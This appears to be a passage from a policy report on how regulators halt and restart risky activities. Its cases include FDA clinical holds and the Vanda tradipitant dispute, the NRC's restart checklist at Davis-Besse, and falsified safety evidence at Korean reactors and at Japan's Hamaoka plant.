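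That sample is old, and it leaves out holds on trials already under way. Newer totals include them but lack a denominator. CDER imposed 380 holds in fiscal year 2022 (259 full and 121 partial), up from 234 in 2018 and 198 in 2012, according to Pink Sheet. The rise could reflect stricter reviewers, more or weaker applications, or both. CBER's holds on cell and gene therapies fell from 147 in 2018 to 70 in 2022. These therapies may still be more likely than conventional drugs to be put on hold. CGTLive's *Cell and Gene Therapy Trials Face Disproportionate Amount of Clinical Holds* (2024) reports that result from an analysis of four years of holds, which a University of Southern California student presented at a conference.

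The best figures on duration also come from cell and gene therapy. Of 33 holds that companies announced between January 2020 and December 2022, the FDA had formally lifted about 80% by the time researchers stopped counting, after an average of 6.2 months. The true average is probably longer, because this figure excludes holds that were still in place. The usual trigger was an adverse event or a patient's death, and the FDA most often asked for a change to the trial protocol. Manufacturing mattered more among CDER's new applications, as one would expect, since nobody has yet taken the drug at that stage.

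Holds of this kind last six months on average, so if the FDA's review takes at most 30 days, most of the delay comes from waiting for the hold letter, running tests, rewriting protocols, or going through further rounds. A faster FDA review would shorten a typical hold by a few weeks at most, unless it also reduced the number of rounds.

### Who gets to see a hold letter

The public usually learns of a hold from the sponsor, if at all. CBER imposed 70 holds on cell and gene therapies in 2022, while researchers found only 33 announced holds covering a three-year period. Their search may have missed some announcements, but most holds probably never became public. Even CBER's yearly totals became public only because Pink Sheet filed a freedom of information request.

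*Responding to a Clinical Hold*, advice for small companies from the National Institutes of Health, tells sponsors to treat a hold as material nonpublic information and to decide whether they need to disclose it. Publicly traded companies have obligations to their investors, but a university or private company may have no such reason to disclose a hold.

When sponsors do disclose a hold, they may leave out some of the FDA's concerns. The evidence for this comes from a later stage, when the FDA refuses to approve a drug for sale. According to the FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026), a 2015 internal analysis found that companies announcing such refusals left out 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and efficacy. Nobody has published a similar comparison for holds, and outsiders can't make one without the letters. But a company that has to explain a hold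 to its investors has much the same reason to play down the problem.

The FDA's 2025 change in disclosure policy applied to rejections of marketing applications, not to clinical holds. That July it released a first batch of rejection letters, all for drugs it had since approved. It later began publishing new letters promptly, including letters about drugs it had not approved. These letters are officially called "complete response letters", but they are different from a sponsor's complete response to a hold. The agency paused publication in April 2026 and released another 14 letters in July, as Fierce Biotech's *FDA plans to release more drug rejection letters as controversial policy resumes* reported. It appeared to have stopped again by 12 November, according to Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026).

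None of these steps made hold letters public. A rule that the FDA planned to propose in October 2026 would cover complete response letters and "not approvable" letters, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure Priorities Across Drug Development* (Studna, 2026) lists the agency's priorities for the coming year and does not name clinical holds among them. In March, the consumer advocacy group CSPI (2026) still described the release of hold letters as a step that could follow if the FDA first agreed to disclose which products were in trials.

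FDA regulations treat even the existence of an application as confidential, which is a legal obstacle to publishing hold letters. Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff, argued on that basis that publishing some rejection letters is "just not legal", in BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty* (2026). Lawyers for an unnamed drugmaker have also complained that one published letter showed competitors how to win approval. Publishing hold letters would raise the same objection at an earlier stage, when a company has more to lose from revealing its plans. But keeping them secret harms safety, because a sponsor testing a similar drug can't learn from a hold it never hears about, and outsiders can't check whether the FDA demanded the same evidence from two companies with the same problem.

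## Repairing the cause or requalifying the whole activity

The FDA mostly asks for a fix to the specific problem that caused a halt, while Japan required every reactor to requalify in full. An authority that has halted something for safety can use either criterion, or one in between, and its choice strongly affects how long the halt lasts.

If the operator only has to repair the cause of the shutdown, it has a short list of tasks. It can hire the right engineers, order parts and estimate a restart date, and reviewers can concentrate on one repair. The approach is also proportionate, because it seems unfair to demand more of the plant that stopped if others may keep running under the existing rules. Demanding more could also be dangerous, because an operator that expects any stop to lead to years of review will hesitate to stop when something looks wrong.

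The case for full requalification is that a halt usually reveals only one defect, and the people who missed it have probably missed others. A repair also restores only the standard that applied before the halt, even if engineers have since learned that it was too low. A wider review can deal with both problems, and it may add little downtime if it runs alongside repairs that would have kept the plant shut anyway.

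### When each criterion fits

Repairing only the cause works best when the operator can explain the cause and test the repair. For example, a chemist who removes an impurity from a drug can measure whether it is gone. If the operator has misdiagnosed the cause, it will repair the wrong thing, and a review limited to that repair may well approve it.

If similar sites share the defect, it probably comes from a common design, supplier or rule, and repairing one site leaves the defect at the others. Every site then needs a check, though not necessarily a full review. In 2002, workers found severe corrosion in part of the reactor at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. The following February, the NRC ordered interim inspections of the same part at all American pressurised water reactors, according to the NRC's *News and Correspondence for 2003*.

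Full requalification makes the most sense when the old standard has failed, as Japan's had at Fukushima. But if an operator broke an adequate rule, a stricter one may add little, and the regulator needs to know why the operator broke the existing one.

The choice also depends on how much the regulator trusts the operator. With a narrow criterion, the regulator takes the operator's word that everything outside the list is in order. It has little reason to do so if the operator's own inspections missed a serious defect for years.

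### A break-even model

The model below is hypothetical and uses no figures from a real plant. Let q be the probability that a wider review would find a serious defect not on the original list. Let L be the expected loss if that defect stays in place, and D the loss from the extra delay, counting only the time after the known repair is complete. The wider review is worthwhile when qL exceeds D, so the break-even probability is D/L.

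Suppose a shut reactor costs $1 million a day and the wider review adds 300 days, which makes D $300 million. Suppose also that the hidden defect has a 1% chance, over the plant's remaining 20 years, of causing an accident that costs $300 billion. L is then $3 billion, and the review pays if q is above 10%. Changing the delay or the danger moves that threshold a long way:

| Extra delay | D | L | Break-even q |
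|---|---|---|---|
| 300 days | $300 million | $3 billion | 10% |
| 60 days | $60 million | $3 billion | 2% |
| 300 days | $300 million | $30 billion | 1% |
| 300 days | $300 million | $600 million | 50% |
| 300 days | $300 million | $150 million | none, since D exceeds L |

Suppose the operator and the regulator agree on the figures in the first row, but the operator thinks q is 4% and the regulator thinks it is 20%. The review would cost $300 million. The operator expects it to avoid $120 million of losses, and the regulator expects it to avoid $600 million. Both have calculated correctly, but the operator would oppose the review and the regulator would support it. With the figures in the third row, both would support it.

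The company and the regulator are unlikely to settle the value of q by argument. The company knows what a day of lost output costs, and engineers can estimate the danger from a defect once they have found it. But q concerns defects that nobody has found, and the best way to measure it is to carry out the review. Until then, the two sides can interpret the same record differently, because years without an incident may mean that the plant is sound or that its inspections miss problems. A regulator that distrusts the company's inspections will assume a higher q, so disagreements about q are often about how far to trust those inspections.

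The model leaves out a third option, restarting first and doing the wider review while the plant runs. If the review takes one year and the risk is spread evenly over 20 years, running the plant during the review exposes people to about a twentieth of L. In the first row that is $150 million, which would not justify a delay costing $300 million even if the review were certain to find a problem. An authority that insists on a full review before restart therefore needs another reason. For example, some inspections are possible only while the reactor is shut, and an operator that is already earning money again may lose interest in finishing the work.

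### The checklist at Davis-Besse

Chapter 0350 of the NRC's inspection manual sets out a procedure that falls between the two criteria. The current edition, *Oversight of Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition* (2023), applies to plants that have shut down because of serious performance problems or a significant event. The NRC's *Implementation of the Reactor Oversight Process at Reactor Facilities* (2025) covers long shutdowns for other reasons, and its *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program for Restart of Reactor Facilities* (2025) covers restarts after permanent closure.

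The head of the NRC's regional office decides whether to use chapter 0350, with the agreement of the agency's director of reactor regulation. An important consideration is whether the operator understands its problems and has a suitable plan for fixing them, in which case ordinary oversight may be enough. The case for chapter 0350 is stronger when the operator is still finding out how far the problems extend.

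The regional head then appoints an oversight panel of NRC managers and inspectors, which draws up a restart checklist. For each issue, the panel records why it is on the list, who is responsible, and which inspection report closes it. The panel also decides which repairs can wait until after the restart, and must give its reasons. It reviews an outside evaluation of the company's safety culture and holds a public meeting near the plant before any approval. When the list is complete, the panel makes a written recommendation. The regional head normally makes the decision, with the agreement of two senior officials at headquarters, although a plant under a formal order may need approval from the commissioners. The panel usually stays in place for three to six months after the restart.

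Davis-Besse tested an earlier edition of this procedure. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, shut the reactor down on 16 February 2002 to refuel it and inspect the vessel head, the steel lid over the reactor core. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked control-rod nozzle in the lid, probably for six to eight years, and had eaten a cavity into the steel. Across about 16.5 square inches, only the lid's stainless-steel lining still held back the coolant, according to the NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005).

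The NRC's first response was largely limited to the damage and its cause. On 13 March it sent FirstEnergy a letter recording six commitments. The company had to preserve the damaged parts, find the root cause, check the rest of the cooling system for similar corrosion, and get its repair plans approved. It also had to assess how dangerous the damage had been and meet the NRC before any restart.

FirstEnergy replaced the lid with one from a cancelled plant at Midland, Michigan. The company could not prove exactly how the corrosion had developed, and the NRC accepted its account only as "plausible". The NRC's *Approval to Restart the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2004) explains that the agency considered this good enough for using the replacement lid. Replacing a whole part reduces how much anyone needs to know about how the old one failed, but it doesn't explain why staff failed to notice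 the damage.

FirstEnergy explained that its staff had relied heavily on their belief that a leak was unlikely. They knew that nozzles would crack eventually, but expected this to happen at other plants first because theirs was relatively new. The NRC replied that the company's attitude had been that cracking "can't happen", according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

The agency set up an oversight panel in April 2002, and the panel issued its first checklist on 16 August. It drew partly on FirstEnergy's own recovery plan, which covered the plant's other systems and its management as well as the reactor lid. The final checklist had 31 items:

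| Part of the checklist | Items | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Root causes | 2 | the corrosion itself, and the organisational and human failures behind it |
| Equipment | 6 | the new lid, the containment building, the emergency sump, the injection pumps, and other systems inside and outside containment |
| Programmes | 9 | including the correction of known faults, leak monitoring, radiation protection, and the accuracy of records sent to the NRC |
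| Organisation | 2 | whether the planned management changes were adequate and whether they worked |
| Readiness | 4 | the restart plan, plant systems, operators and tests |
| Licensing | 7 | six questions about the replacement lid and one about testing the injection systems |
| The March 2002 letter | 1 | completion of the six commitments |

Only about a third of these items concerned the damaged lid, its replacement or the original letter. The rest were about whether FirstEnergy could run the plant safely. This was still less than full requalification, because the NRC was mostly checking the plant against its existing licence and rules rather than a new standard.

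The NRC approved the restart on 8 March 2004, almost 25 months after the shutdown, although some problems remained. Inspectors saw deficiencies in the programme for correcting known faults, for example, but judged the improvements sufficient for a restart and accepted FirstEnergy's commitments to address the rest. The agency also ordered annual independent assessments of operations, engineering, fault correction and safety culture for five years. The panel was still meeting in December 2004, according to the NRC's *0350 Oversight Panel for 2004*. NRC staff later concluded that the company had met the terms of the order, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

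Some critics thought no checklist could be enough to justify a restart. The campaign group Public Citizen, in *NRC Should Revoke FirstEnergy’s License for Davis-Besse Reactor* (2004), asked the agency to refuse the restart and withdraw the licence.

### Whether the wider review paid

The wider review at Davis-Besse found serious defects unrelated to the corroded lid. After a large leak, water collects in a sump at the bottom of the containment building, and pumps send it back through the core. FirstEnergy discovered that loose insulation and unsuitable paint could block the screen over the sump, and that debris in the water could damage the high-pressure injection pumps. The paint problem dated from the plant's construction and the pump problem from its original design, so both had gone unnoticed since the 1970s.

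Each of the three defects made the others more dangerous. The corroded lid made a large leak more likely, and the sump and pumps were meant to keep the core cool after such a leak. The NRC estimated that together the defects had added 6 in 1,000 to the probability of core damage over one year. With the lid in good condition, the sump defect alone would have added only a few in a million, and the pump defect a similar amount.

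Those estimates make the value of the wider review less obvious than the list of discoveries suggests. If the sump defect adds five in a million to the annual chance of an accident, it adds 1 in 10,000 over 20 years. Under the model's constructed costs, which include $300 billion for an accident, L is then $30 million, and finding the defect would justify about 30 days of delay. But the NRC's calculations for the sump ranged up to about five in 100,000 a year, which would raise L to $300 million and justify 300 days.

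The low figure assumes that the new lid removed the unusual danger of a leak. FirstEnergy had neglected leaking boric acid for years, so in 2002 the NRC had good reason to doubt that the lid was the only weak point. The wider review gave the agency a basis for using the low figure, and the calculation leaves out that benefit. Still, finding a defect doesn't by itself prove the search was worth the delay, because q can be high while L is small.

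### Conditions added during the review

The checklist grew while FirstEnergy was working through it. In the NRC's *Davis-Besse Oversight Panel Restart Checklist, Revision 1* (2002), issued on 30 October, the panel added the sump and the radiation protection programme and warned that it would keep revising the list. Later versions added four more items, including the injection pumps and the accuracy of the company's records.

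At least one of these additions delayed the restart. Nuclear Engineering International reported that FirstEnergy hoped in early 2003 to restart in April, but that the filters it then designed to protect the pumps did not clear themselves of debris properly in tests, which caused a further delay. The NRC accepted a modified design only on 11 February 2004, less than a month before it approved the restart. An inspection of the plant's readiness in December 2003 had found other faults that needed a follow-up.

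An operator and a regulator can interpret such a list differently. The operator has committed money and staff to one set of requirements, and each addition makes the restart date it gave investors less credible. It may suspect that the regulator will always find something else. The lawyer Marc Scheineson made a similar complaint about repeated rounds of FDA questions. The regulator would consider it absurd to ignore a defect because it appeared after the first list, and would find that hard to defend if an accident followed.

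The dates help to show whether the panel added items because of new evidence or because it had changed its standard. FirstEnergy identified the sump problem on 4 September 2002 and the pump problem on 22 October, both after the first checklist. The panel could not have listed them earlier, and the evidence came from the company itself. The check on the company's records, however, is so general that the panel could have included it from the start, so an operator would have more reason to object to its late addition.

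It also helps to ask whether the regulator would demand the same of a plant that is still running. The NRC found conditions that favoured sump blockage at several other pressurised water reactors and in 2003 asked their operators about the problem, but Davis-Besse had to fix its sump before it could restart. A day without power costs roughly the same whether a plant is already shut or has to stop, so only a worse defect or less trust in its operator can justify treating the shut plant more strictly. The NRC had grounds to distrust the operator of Davis-Besse, but it would not have had such grounds at every halted plant.

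Under the current manual, the panel can add an issue unrelated to the original shutdown to the checklist only if it meets one of seven written criteria. One criterion covers any finding that the NRC rates White or higher on its risk scale, which runs from Green through White and Yellow to Red. The sump problem was rated Yellow and the pump and radiation problems White, so all of them would qualify today. The NRC is also supposed to get the operator's agreement to changes in the checklist, although a company that needs the agency's permission to restart isn't in a strong position to refuse.

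Another of the seven criteria is much looser. It lets the panel add an issue if the NRC lacks assurance that the operator "can or will conduct its activities without undue risk". A regulator needs this kind of power, because a company can replace every faulty part and still be careless. But a company can't measure the NRC's confidence the way it can measure the flow through a pump, so it can't know in advance how much evidence will be enough.

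A growing checklist may also discourage honesty. If every defect a company reports during a halt makes the halt longer, the company has a reason to stop looking. The panel can reduce that risk by letting minor repairs wait until after the restart. It can also review whether the company is willing to look for its own faults, as the NRC did at Davis-Besse by inspecting whether workers felt free to raise safety concerns.

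## Resuming in part

A regulator can let part of a halted activity resume while the rest stays stopped. In drug trials, the FDA does this with a partial clinical hold. Nearly a third of CDER's holds in fiscal year 2022 were partial.

### What a partial hold leaves running

CDER's manual describes two forms of partial hold. The FDA can block one trial, or one part of a trial, while other work under the same IND continues. It can also let every trial proposed so far go ahead and block later ones until the sponsor fixes the deficiencies.

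Whether patients already on the drug may keep taking it depends on what the order covers. If the whole study is suspended, they normally have to stop, according to the FDA's CBER manual, *Administrative Processing of Clinical Holds for Investigational New Drug Applications* (2023). An exception makes sense when stopping suddenly would be more dangerous than continuing. Patients need no exception if the order doesn't cover their part of the study. A ban on new enrolment doesn't change their treatment, while a cap on duration means each patient stops taking the drug on reaching the limit.

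The FDA can replace a full hold with a partial one when the sponsor's complete response satisfies it on some points but not others. Suppose the FDA has stopped a trial because the plan lacks heart monitoring and the animal tests don't cover the highest dose. The sponsor can write a monitoring plan in a week, but new animal tests would take months. The sponsor gains little by sending the plan alone, because a partial response doesn't start the 30-day clock. It does better to submit the plan and argue in the same response that the existing animal data are good enough for lower doses. The FDA may then allow the low doses and keep the high ones on hold.

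The two manuals don't list the restrictions that reviewers may choose. The usual ones fall into six types, shown here with hypothetical examples:

| Condition | Example | Harm it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lower dose | 10 mg may resume, 50 mg stays on hold | harm that begins above 10 mg |
| Excluded groups | people with liver disease may not join | harm to people with undiagnosed liver disease |
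| Staggered dosing | one person takes the drug, and the next waits a week | harm that takes longer than a week |
| Added monitoring | blood tests every week instead of every month | harm that blood tests don't detect |
| Cap on duration | nobody takes the drug for more than 12 weeks | harm from longer use |
| Board review | the data and safety monitoring board checks each group's results before the next group starts | harm too rare to appear in a small group |

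A lower dose or a cap on duration reduces how much of the drug each person receives. Staggered dosing and board review reduce how many people receive it before a warning appears. Monitoring can give doctors time to act, but it doesn't reduce exposure.

Each condition also has a drawback. If a trial excludes people with liver disease, its results provide little evidence about whether they can take the drug later. A dose low enough to be safe may be too low to work, in which case participants take a risk and nobody learns whether the drug helps. A lower dose doesn't guarantee safety either, since patients have died in trials that restarted at a lower dose.

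### Vanda's dispute over a dog study

The best-documented dispute over a partial hold concerns a cap on trial duration. Vanda Pharmaceuticals was developing tradipitant, a drug for gastroparesis, a chronic but non-fatal disorder that causes nausea, vomiting and abdominal pain. According to the court's opinion in *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Food and Drug Administration* (FindLaw), Vanda applied in September 2016 to run a four-week trial, supported by six-month studies in rats and three-month studies in dogs, and the FDA let it proceed.

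In April 2018 Vanda asked to extend the trial by 12 months. The FDA refused unless the company first ran a nine-month toxicity study in a non-rodent species. Vanda then proposed an eight-week extension, which the agency accepted because it brought the total to only about three months. The company asked for 12 months twice more. On 19 December 2018 the FDA imposed a partial hold on the long trial, saying Vanda did not have enough animal data to support human trials beyond three months.

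Vanda sued in February 2019, arguing that the FDA had never found an unreasonable risk that called for the longer study, and had cited only a nonbinding guidance document rather than a statute or regulation that required it (Vanda Pharmaceuticals, 2019). Vanda also objected that the study would waste the lives of dogs.

The FDA soon asked the court to send the decision back so the agency could reconsider it and explain it properly. The lawyer Koblitz (2019) reported in *A Doggone Shame for Vanda* that Vanda supported this but wanted the court to cancel the hold in the meantime. The court paused the lawsuit for 45 days, and the hold stayed in place.

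The agency then reached the same decision with a much longer explanation. It pointed to signs of toxicity in the existing dog studies and said it needed to see whether these signs got worse with longer use. Two strains of rat had given different results, so a second species could help show which result was relevant to people. The FDA also cited research in which long animal studies revealed harm that shorter ones had missed.

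In early 2020 the court ruled for the FDA without deciding whether the dog study was necessary. The legal test was whether the evidence before the agency permitted its decision, and whether the agency had rationally connected the facts to its choice. Courts defer most to an agency's scientific judgments within its own field. Vanda therefore had to show that the FDA's reading of the evidence was unreasonable, which is much harder than showing that another reading was better.

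Vanda's objection to the guidance document may have been valid when the company sued, but the court did not decide that question because the FDA's new explanation relied instead on the regulation and on evidence about the drug. Vanda also complained that the FDA had added new studies to support its position without considering the company's own new evidence. The court answered that Vanda had no legal right to a rebuttal at that stage. The company could have sent its evidence to the FDA with an ordinary request to lift the hold.

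Vanda's scientific argument was that the FDA had not shown that harm in dogs predicts harm in people. The court agreed that the agency had cited no studies for its general claim that animal findings apply to humans, but held that American drug law already assumes a connection. That answer was legally sound, but it doesn't settle how much a nine-month dog study would have revealed about tradipitant.

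Koblitz (2020), in *Paw Shucks*, thought the outcome had been almost certain and wondered what Vanda had hoped to gain. The lawsuit did get the company the full explanation that the original hold letter had lacked. But the FDA was able to write it after Vanda sued, while the hold remained in force, so the lawsuit corrected the poor explanation without letting the company restart any sooner.

### What became of the hold

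According to Vanda Pharmaceuticals' annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), the 12-week limit on gastroparesis trials was still in force seven years later. The drug, tradipitant, also failed to reduce nausea significantly more than a placebo at week 12 of a phase 3 trial, and in September 2024 the FDA refused to approve it for gastroparesis. Vanda says a further analysis, which excluded patients who used other medicines and adjusted for missed doses, showed a clear benefit. The FDA did not accept this as substantial evidence that the drug works.

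Some patients have taken tradipitant for longer than 12 weeks anyway. Expanded access lets a patient receive an unapproved drug as treatment outside a trial, and the FDA first allowed one gastroparesis patient to take tradipitant this way in July 2020. Each permission lasts up to six months, and patients can ask to renew it. Several who had benefited in Vanda's studies later received the drug through expanded access, while the FDA turned others down.

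Allowing one patient six months of treatment while forbidding it in a trial is easier to defend if the patient has already improved on the drug. A known benefit can justify a risk that would be too high for someone who may not benefit at all. But the arrangement is a poor way to learn about long-term harm, because the patients are few and, having done well on the drug, may also tolerate it better than most.

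In December 2025, the FDA lifted a separate partial hold on the same drug, tradipitant, which had limited Vanda's motion sickness protocol to 90 doses. Vanda Pharmaceuticals (2025) had announced in October that the agency had agreed to an expedited review of the hold. According to Vanda's *FDA Lifts Partial Clinical Hold on Tradipitant for Motion Sickness* (2025), the FDA accepted that motion sickness is a short-lived reaction and not a chronic condition, so the company did not need to run a further six-month dog study. Barrie (2025) reported in *FDA approves Vanda Pharmaceuticals’ motion sickness drug Nereus* that the agency approved the drug for motion sickness, under the name Nereus, later in December.

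Vanda got this restriction lifted by changing the FDA's view of how people would use the drug. Lifting it seems reasonable for someone who takes a capsule on a few journeys a year. A person who works on a boat could exceed 90 doses fairly quickly, so the decision depends on most users being occasional travellers.

The change did not extend to gastroparesis, which patients would treat for months or years. On 27 April 2026 Vanda sued again over a partial hold on long-term study of the drug in that disorder, according to Bloomberg Law's *Vanda Sues FDA Over Suspended Drug Study for Stomach Disorder* (2026). The FDA may have issued a new order, because Vanda now disputes two reasons the agency gave, and the 2018 decision listed one deficiency.

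### Raising a reactor's power in steps

A reactor restart also happens in stages. Operators raise the power to a set level and keep it there while they compare temperatures, pressures and vibration with the expected values. The level is called a hold point if they need someone to approve the results before going higher. The reactor produces less heat at low power, so operators have less to remove if a fault forces a shutdown.

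Nuclear News reported that the first start at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, in January 2026, ended after only a few hours because of the alarm. The reactor began sending power to the grid on 16 February, a week after the second attempt, according to JAIF. TEPCO then planned to start commercial operation on 18 March, but the generator leak delayed it until April, 85 days after the first start.

The delays are evidence that the stages were useful. The alarm interrupted the start-up before the reactor had supplied any electricity, and TEPCO dealt with both the alarm and the leak before the NRA gave its final confirmation. If the NRA had allowed full commercial operation on the first day, it would have had less opportunity to insist that TEPCO deal with such problems first.

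### Harms that pass every stage

Staged resumption works well for harms that appear early and grow with the dose or reactor power, because a small exposure gives a warning before many people face a large one. A stage with more participants is more likely to reveal the harm. If each of n participants has a probability p of showing the harm during a stage, the chance of seeing at least one case is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

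The figures below are for a hypothetical drug that eventually harms one patient in ten at full dose:

| When the harm appears | p during the stage | Chance of seeing it in 10 people | Chance of seeing it in 30 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, in a stage at full dose | 10% | 65% | 96% |
| Early and in proportion to dose, in a stage at half dose | 5% | 40% | 79% |
| Early, but only above half dose, in a stage at half dose | 0 | 0 | 0 |
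| After six months, in a stage of three months | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last two rows, a trial with 10,000 people would look as safe as a trial with ten. Finding no harm in those cases is no evidence that the harm doesn't exist, though it may well make everyone more confident. The same would be true of an AI training run if a dangerous behaviour appeared only in models larger than the one tested.

Starting small can also fail to limit harms that appear slowly. If ten people join a trial each month and the drug takes a year to injure anyone, 120 people will have started taking it before the first injury appears. Staggering the doses by a week would hardly help.

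Reactors have the same weakness. The corrosion at Davis-Besse took years to develop, so a pause of a few days at half power would not have revealed it. Operators could also have raised the reactor to full power many times without learning that the sump screen might clog, because the plant would use the sump only after a large leak.

Outside events can also occur at any stage of a restart. On 20 April 2026, four days after Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 entered commercial operation, a magnitude 7.7 earthquake struck off Japan's north-eastern coast. The NRA reported no abnormalities at any nuclear facility. Increasing power at No. 6 had tested its generator but could not test how the plant would behave in a major earthquake nearby.

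Evidence about these hazards has to come from other sources. Engineers can test a sump screen with debris in a laboratory, and toxicologists can give a drug to animals for longer than anyone has yet given it to people. This is the best argument for the FDA's position against Vanda. Treating another hundred patients for 12 weeks would add almost nothing to what is known about the effects of a year's use, so the agency wanted nine months of data from dogs.

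It also explains why the cap on tradipitant lasted so long. The FDA wanted more evidence before it would allow longer trials, but the trials it did allow could not produce that evidence, and Vanda refused to run the study that could. A partial hold leads to a full restart only if the permitted work can produce the missing evidence or the sponsor is willing to get it another way.

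## Restart after falsified safety evidence

A regulator can approve a restart only if it trusts the evidence. If part of that evidence was forged, the regulator has to get genuine evidence to replace it and decide how much of the rest it still trusts. Falsified leak rates created this problem at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. South Korea dealt with it well enough to restart five reactors within months, but after a similar discovery in Japan, the Hamaoka plant had to start the approval process over.

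### Forged certificates and cable tests in South Korea

Nuclear operators rely on certificates to show that parts meet the required standard, since they don't test every part they buy. In November 2012 the South Korean government announced that eight suppliers had forged about 60 such certificates, covering 7,682 parts delivered since 2003 to Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), the state-owned company that runs all the country's reactors. The parts included fuses, cooling fans and power switches, according to World Nuclear News' *Korea probes forged quality certificates*. They were worth about 820 million won (less than $800,000) in total, and the government did not consider them critical to safety.

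Most of the parts were in two reactors, Yonggwang 5 and 6 (later renamed Hanbit 5 and 6). KHNP shut both down to replace the parts, but replaced those in three other affected reactors while they kept running. The Nuclear Safety and Security Commission (NSSC), South Korea's regulator, extended the search to all 23 reactors and eventually counted 13,794 parts with forged papers, 6,494 of them in use. Once KHNP had replaced the parts and completed the safety checks, the NSSC cleared Yonggwang 5 on 31 December and Yonggwang 6 two days later, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korean units restart after probe*. The halt lasted about eight weeks.

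A part with a forged certificate may still be sound. The World Nuclear Association notes that some frauds involve genuine items with false test certificates. But with parts this cheap, replacing them all was probably quicker than finding out which were sound.

The next forgery involved control cables, which carry signals between safety equipment and the control room and would be needed in an accident. An anonymous tip led investigators to the cables in April 2013. A Korean testing firm had sent some of the cable tests to a Canadian laboratory, and some samples failed. An employee of the Korean firm then altered the results, according to World Nuclear News' *New component issues idle Korean reactors*. The New York Times' *Scandal in South Korea Over Nuclear Revelations* (2013) reported that prosecutors also charged officials at the company that designs the plants with taking bribes from the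 testing firm to accept the cables.

In May the NSSC ordered Shin-Kori 2 and Shin-Wolsong 1 to shut down. It also kept Shin-Kori 1 from restarting after maintenance and blocked the start of a new reactor, Shin-Wolsong 2. The government expected summer demand of 79,000 megawatts and now had only about 77,000 megawatts of supply, but the NSSC still insisted that KHNP replace the cables before the reactors could run.

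도 (2014), in *신고리 1, 2호기 재가동의 의의와 경위 및 향후 계획*, describes the work at Shin-Kori 1 and 2, which he managed. Each reactor had 90 of the suspect cables, about 6 kilometres in total, serving 68 valves inside the reactor building. KHNP bought new cable from a different manufacturer. The new cable matched a type that had passed its tests in 1995, so the rules did not require another test, but KHNP ran one anyway with an inspector present. Technicians exposed samples to the heat and radiation of 40 years' service, then to the radiation expected in an accident. They then simulated accident conditions for five days, checking the samples' insulation during the test. KHNP also invited local residents to watch the cable replacement.

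The NSSC had expected the replacement to take about four months. It approved the restart of all three reactors at the beginning of January 2014 (Dalton, 2014, *Regulator Approves Restart Of South Korean Reactors*). Shin-Kori 1 resumed generation on 4 January and Shin-Kori 2 on 11 January, 228 days after it stopped.

The forged report had concealed a real defect. When KHNP tested the suspect cable at Shin-Kori 3 and 4, which were still under construction, it failed both a fire test and a test of its performance after a large loss of cooling water. World Nuclear News' *Recabling delays Shin Kori start ups* reported that the failures would probably delay the start of both reactors by a year.

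### The wider search and its cost

Finding one forged document is a reason to check the others. By 2015 the NSSC had found 2,134 forged test reports among 289,983 from the previous ten years, according to Cho and Shim's *Application Status of Korean Equipment Qualification Accreditation Program*. Even a rate as low as 0.7% isn't very reassuring, because one altered test can put the same bad cable into several reactors. Investigators found another 3,408 test reports that were unclear or that they could not verify, according to the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE International (2020). Unless KHNP replaced everything those reports covered, the restarted reactors still contained some equipment whose test reports nobody could confirm.

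Prosecutors indicted 100 people, including a former KHNP chief executive and a vice-president of its parent company, according to World Nuclear News' *Indictments for South Korea forgery scandal*. A court sentenced an adviser to the cable manufacturer to ten years in prison.

Eco-Business' *Stung by scandal, South Korea weighs up cost of curbing nuclear power* reports that politicians at a parliamentary hearing in October 2013 estimated the scandals had cost KHNP nearly 3 trillion won ($2.8 billion) in new cables, lost electricity sales and replacement power. KHNP's chief executive confirmed the figure. The final cost was probably higher, because three reactors were still waiting to restart.

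### How Chubu Electric chose its earthquakes

Hamaoka is the only nuclear plant owned by Chubu Electric Power, a utility in central Japan. It is in an area where the government expects a very large earthquake along the Nankai Trough, an undersea trench off the Pacific coast. Chubu shut the plant down in 2011 at the government's request. In 2014 and 2015, it applied for conformity reviews of reactors No. 3 and No. 4.

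Engineers estimate the strongest shaking by simulation, because nobody can predict exactly how the ground will move in a future earthquake. Chubu told the NRA that it would generate 20 random versions of the seismic waves for each case and use the one closest to their average.

*Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion* (Kamisawa, 2026), an article for an anti-nuclear group, describes two methods that Chubu has admitted its staff used instead. From about 2012, staff produced batch after batch of waves until they got a result they wanted. From 2018, they also picked the wave first, then selected 19 others to make it look closest to the average. Chubu traces the second method to a meeting in May 2018, when the NRA asked for a harsher assumption about a fault just west of the plant.

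The submitted figures could look correct to a reviewer. Suppose honest simulations average 1,000 gal (a unit of ground acceleration), but the staff want 800. They pick a wave of 800 and keep 19 others that also average 800. A reviewer who checks the arithmetic will agree that the chosen wave is closest to the average. The staff could also get the answer they want by running repeated batches. If one honest batch in ten gives a low enough wave, the chance of getting at least one from 20 batches is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

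### From the tip to the withdrawal

The NRA learned of the fraud from an outside tip in February 2025 and began interviewing Chubu's staff that May. Chubu made the matter public on 5 January 2026. Two days later the NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, called it "a fabrication of screening data" and said the agency would suspend the review, according to Jiji Press' *Japan NRA Blasts Chubu Electric over N-Plant Data Fraud* (2026).

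Chubu sent the NRA its own account on 31 March. It had selected 225 cases for examination and found that staff had used the repeated-batch method in at least 105 of them. In another 77 it could not determine whether staff had used either method.

On 1 July, the NRA's secretariat announced that Chubu had overwritten data after the agency's investigation began, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026). Yamanaka said he suspected a cover-up. Inspectors also found that Chubu had kept almost no records of how it set the maximum ground motion, as Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026) reported.

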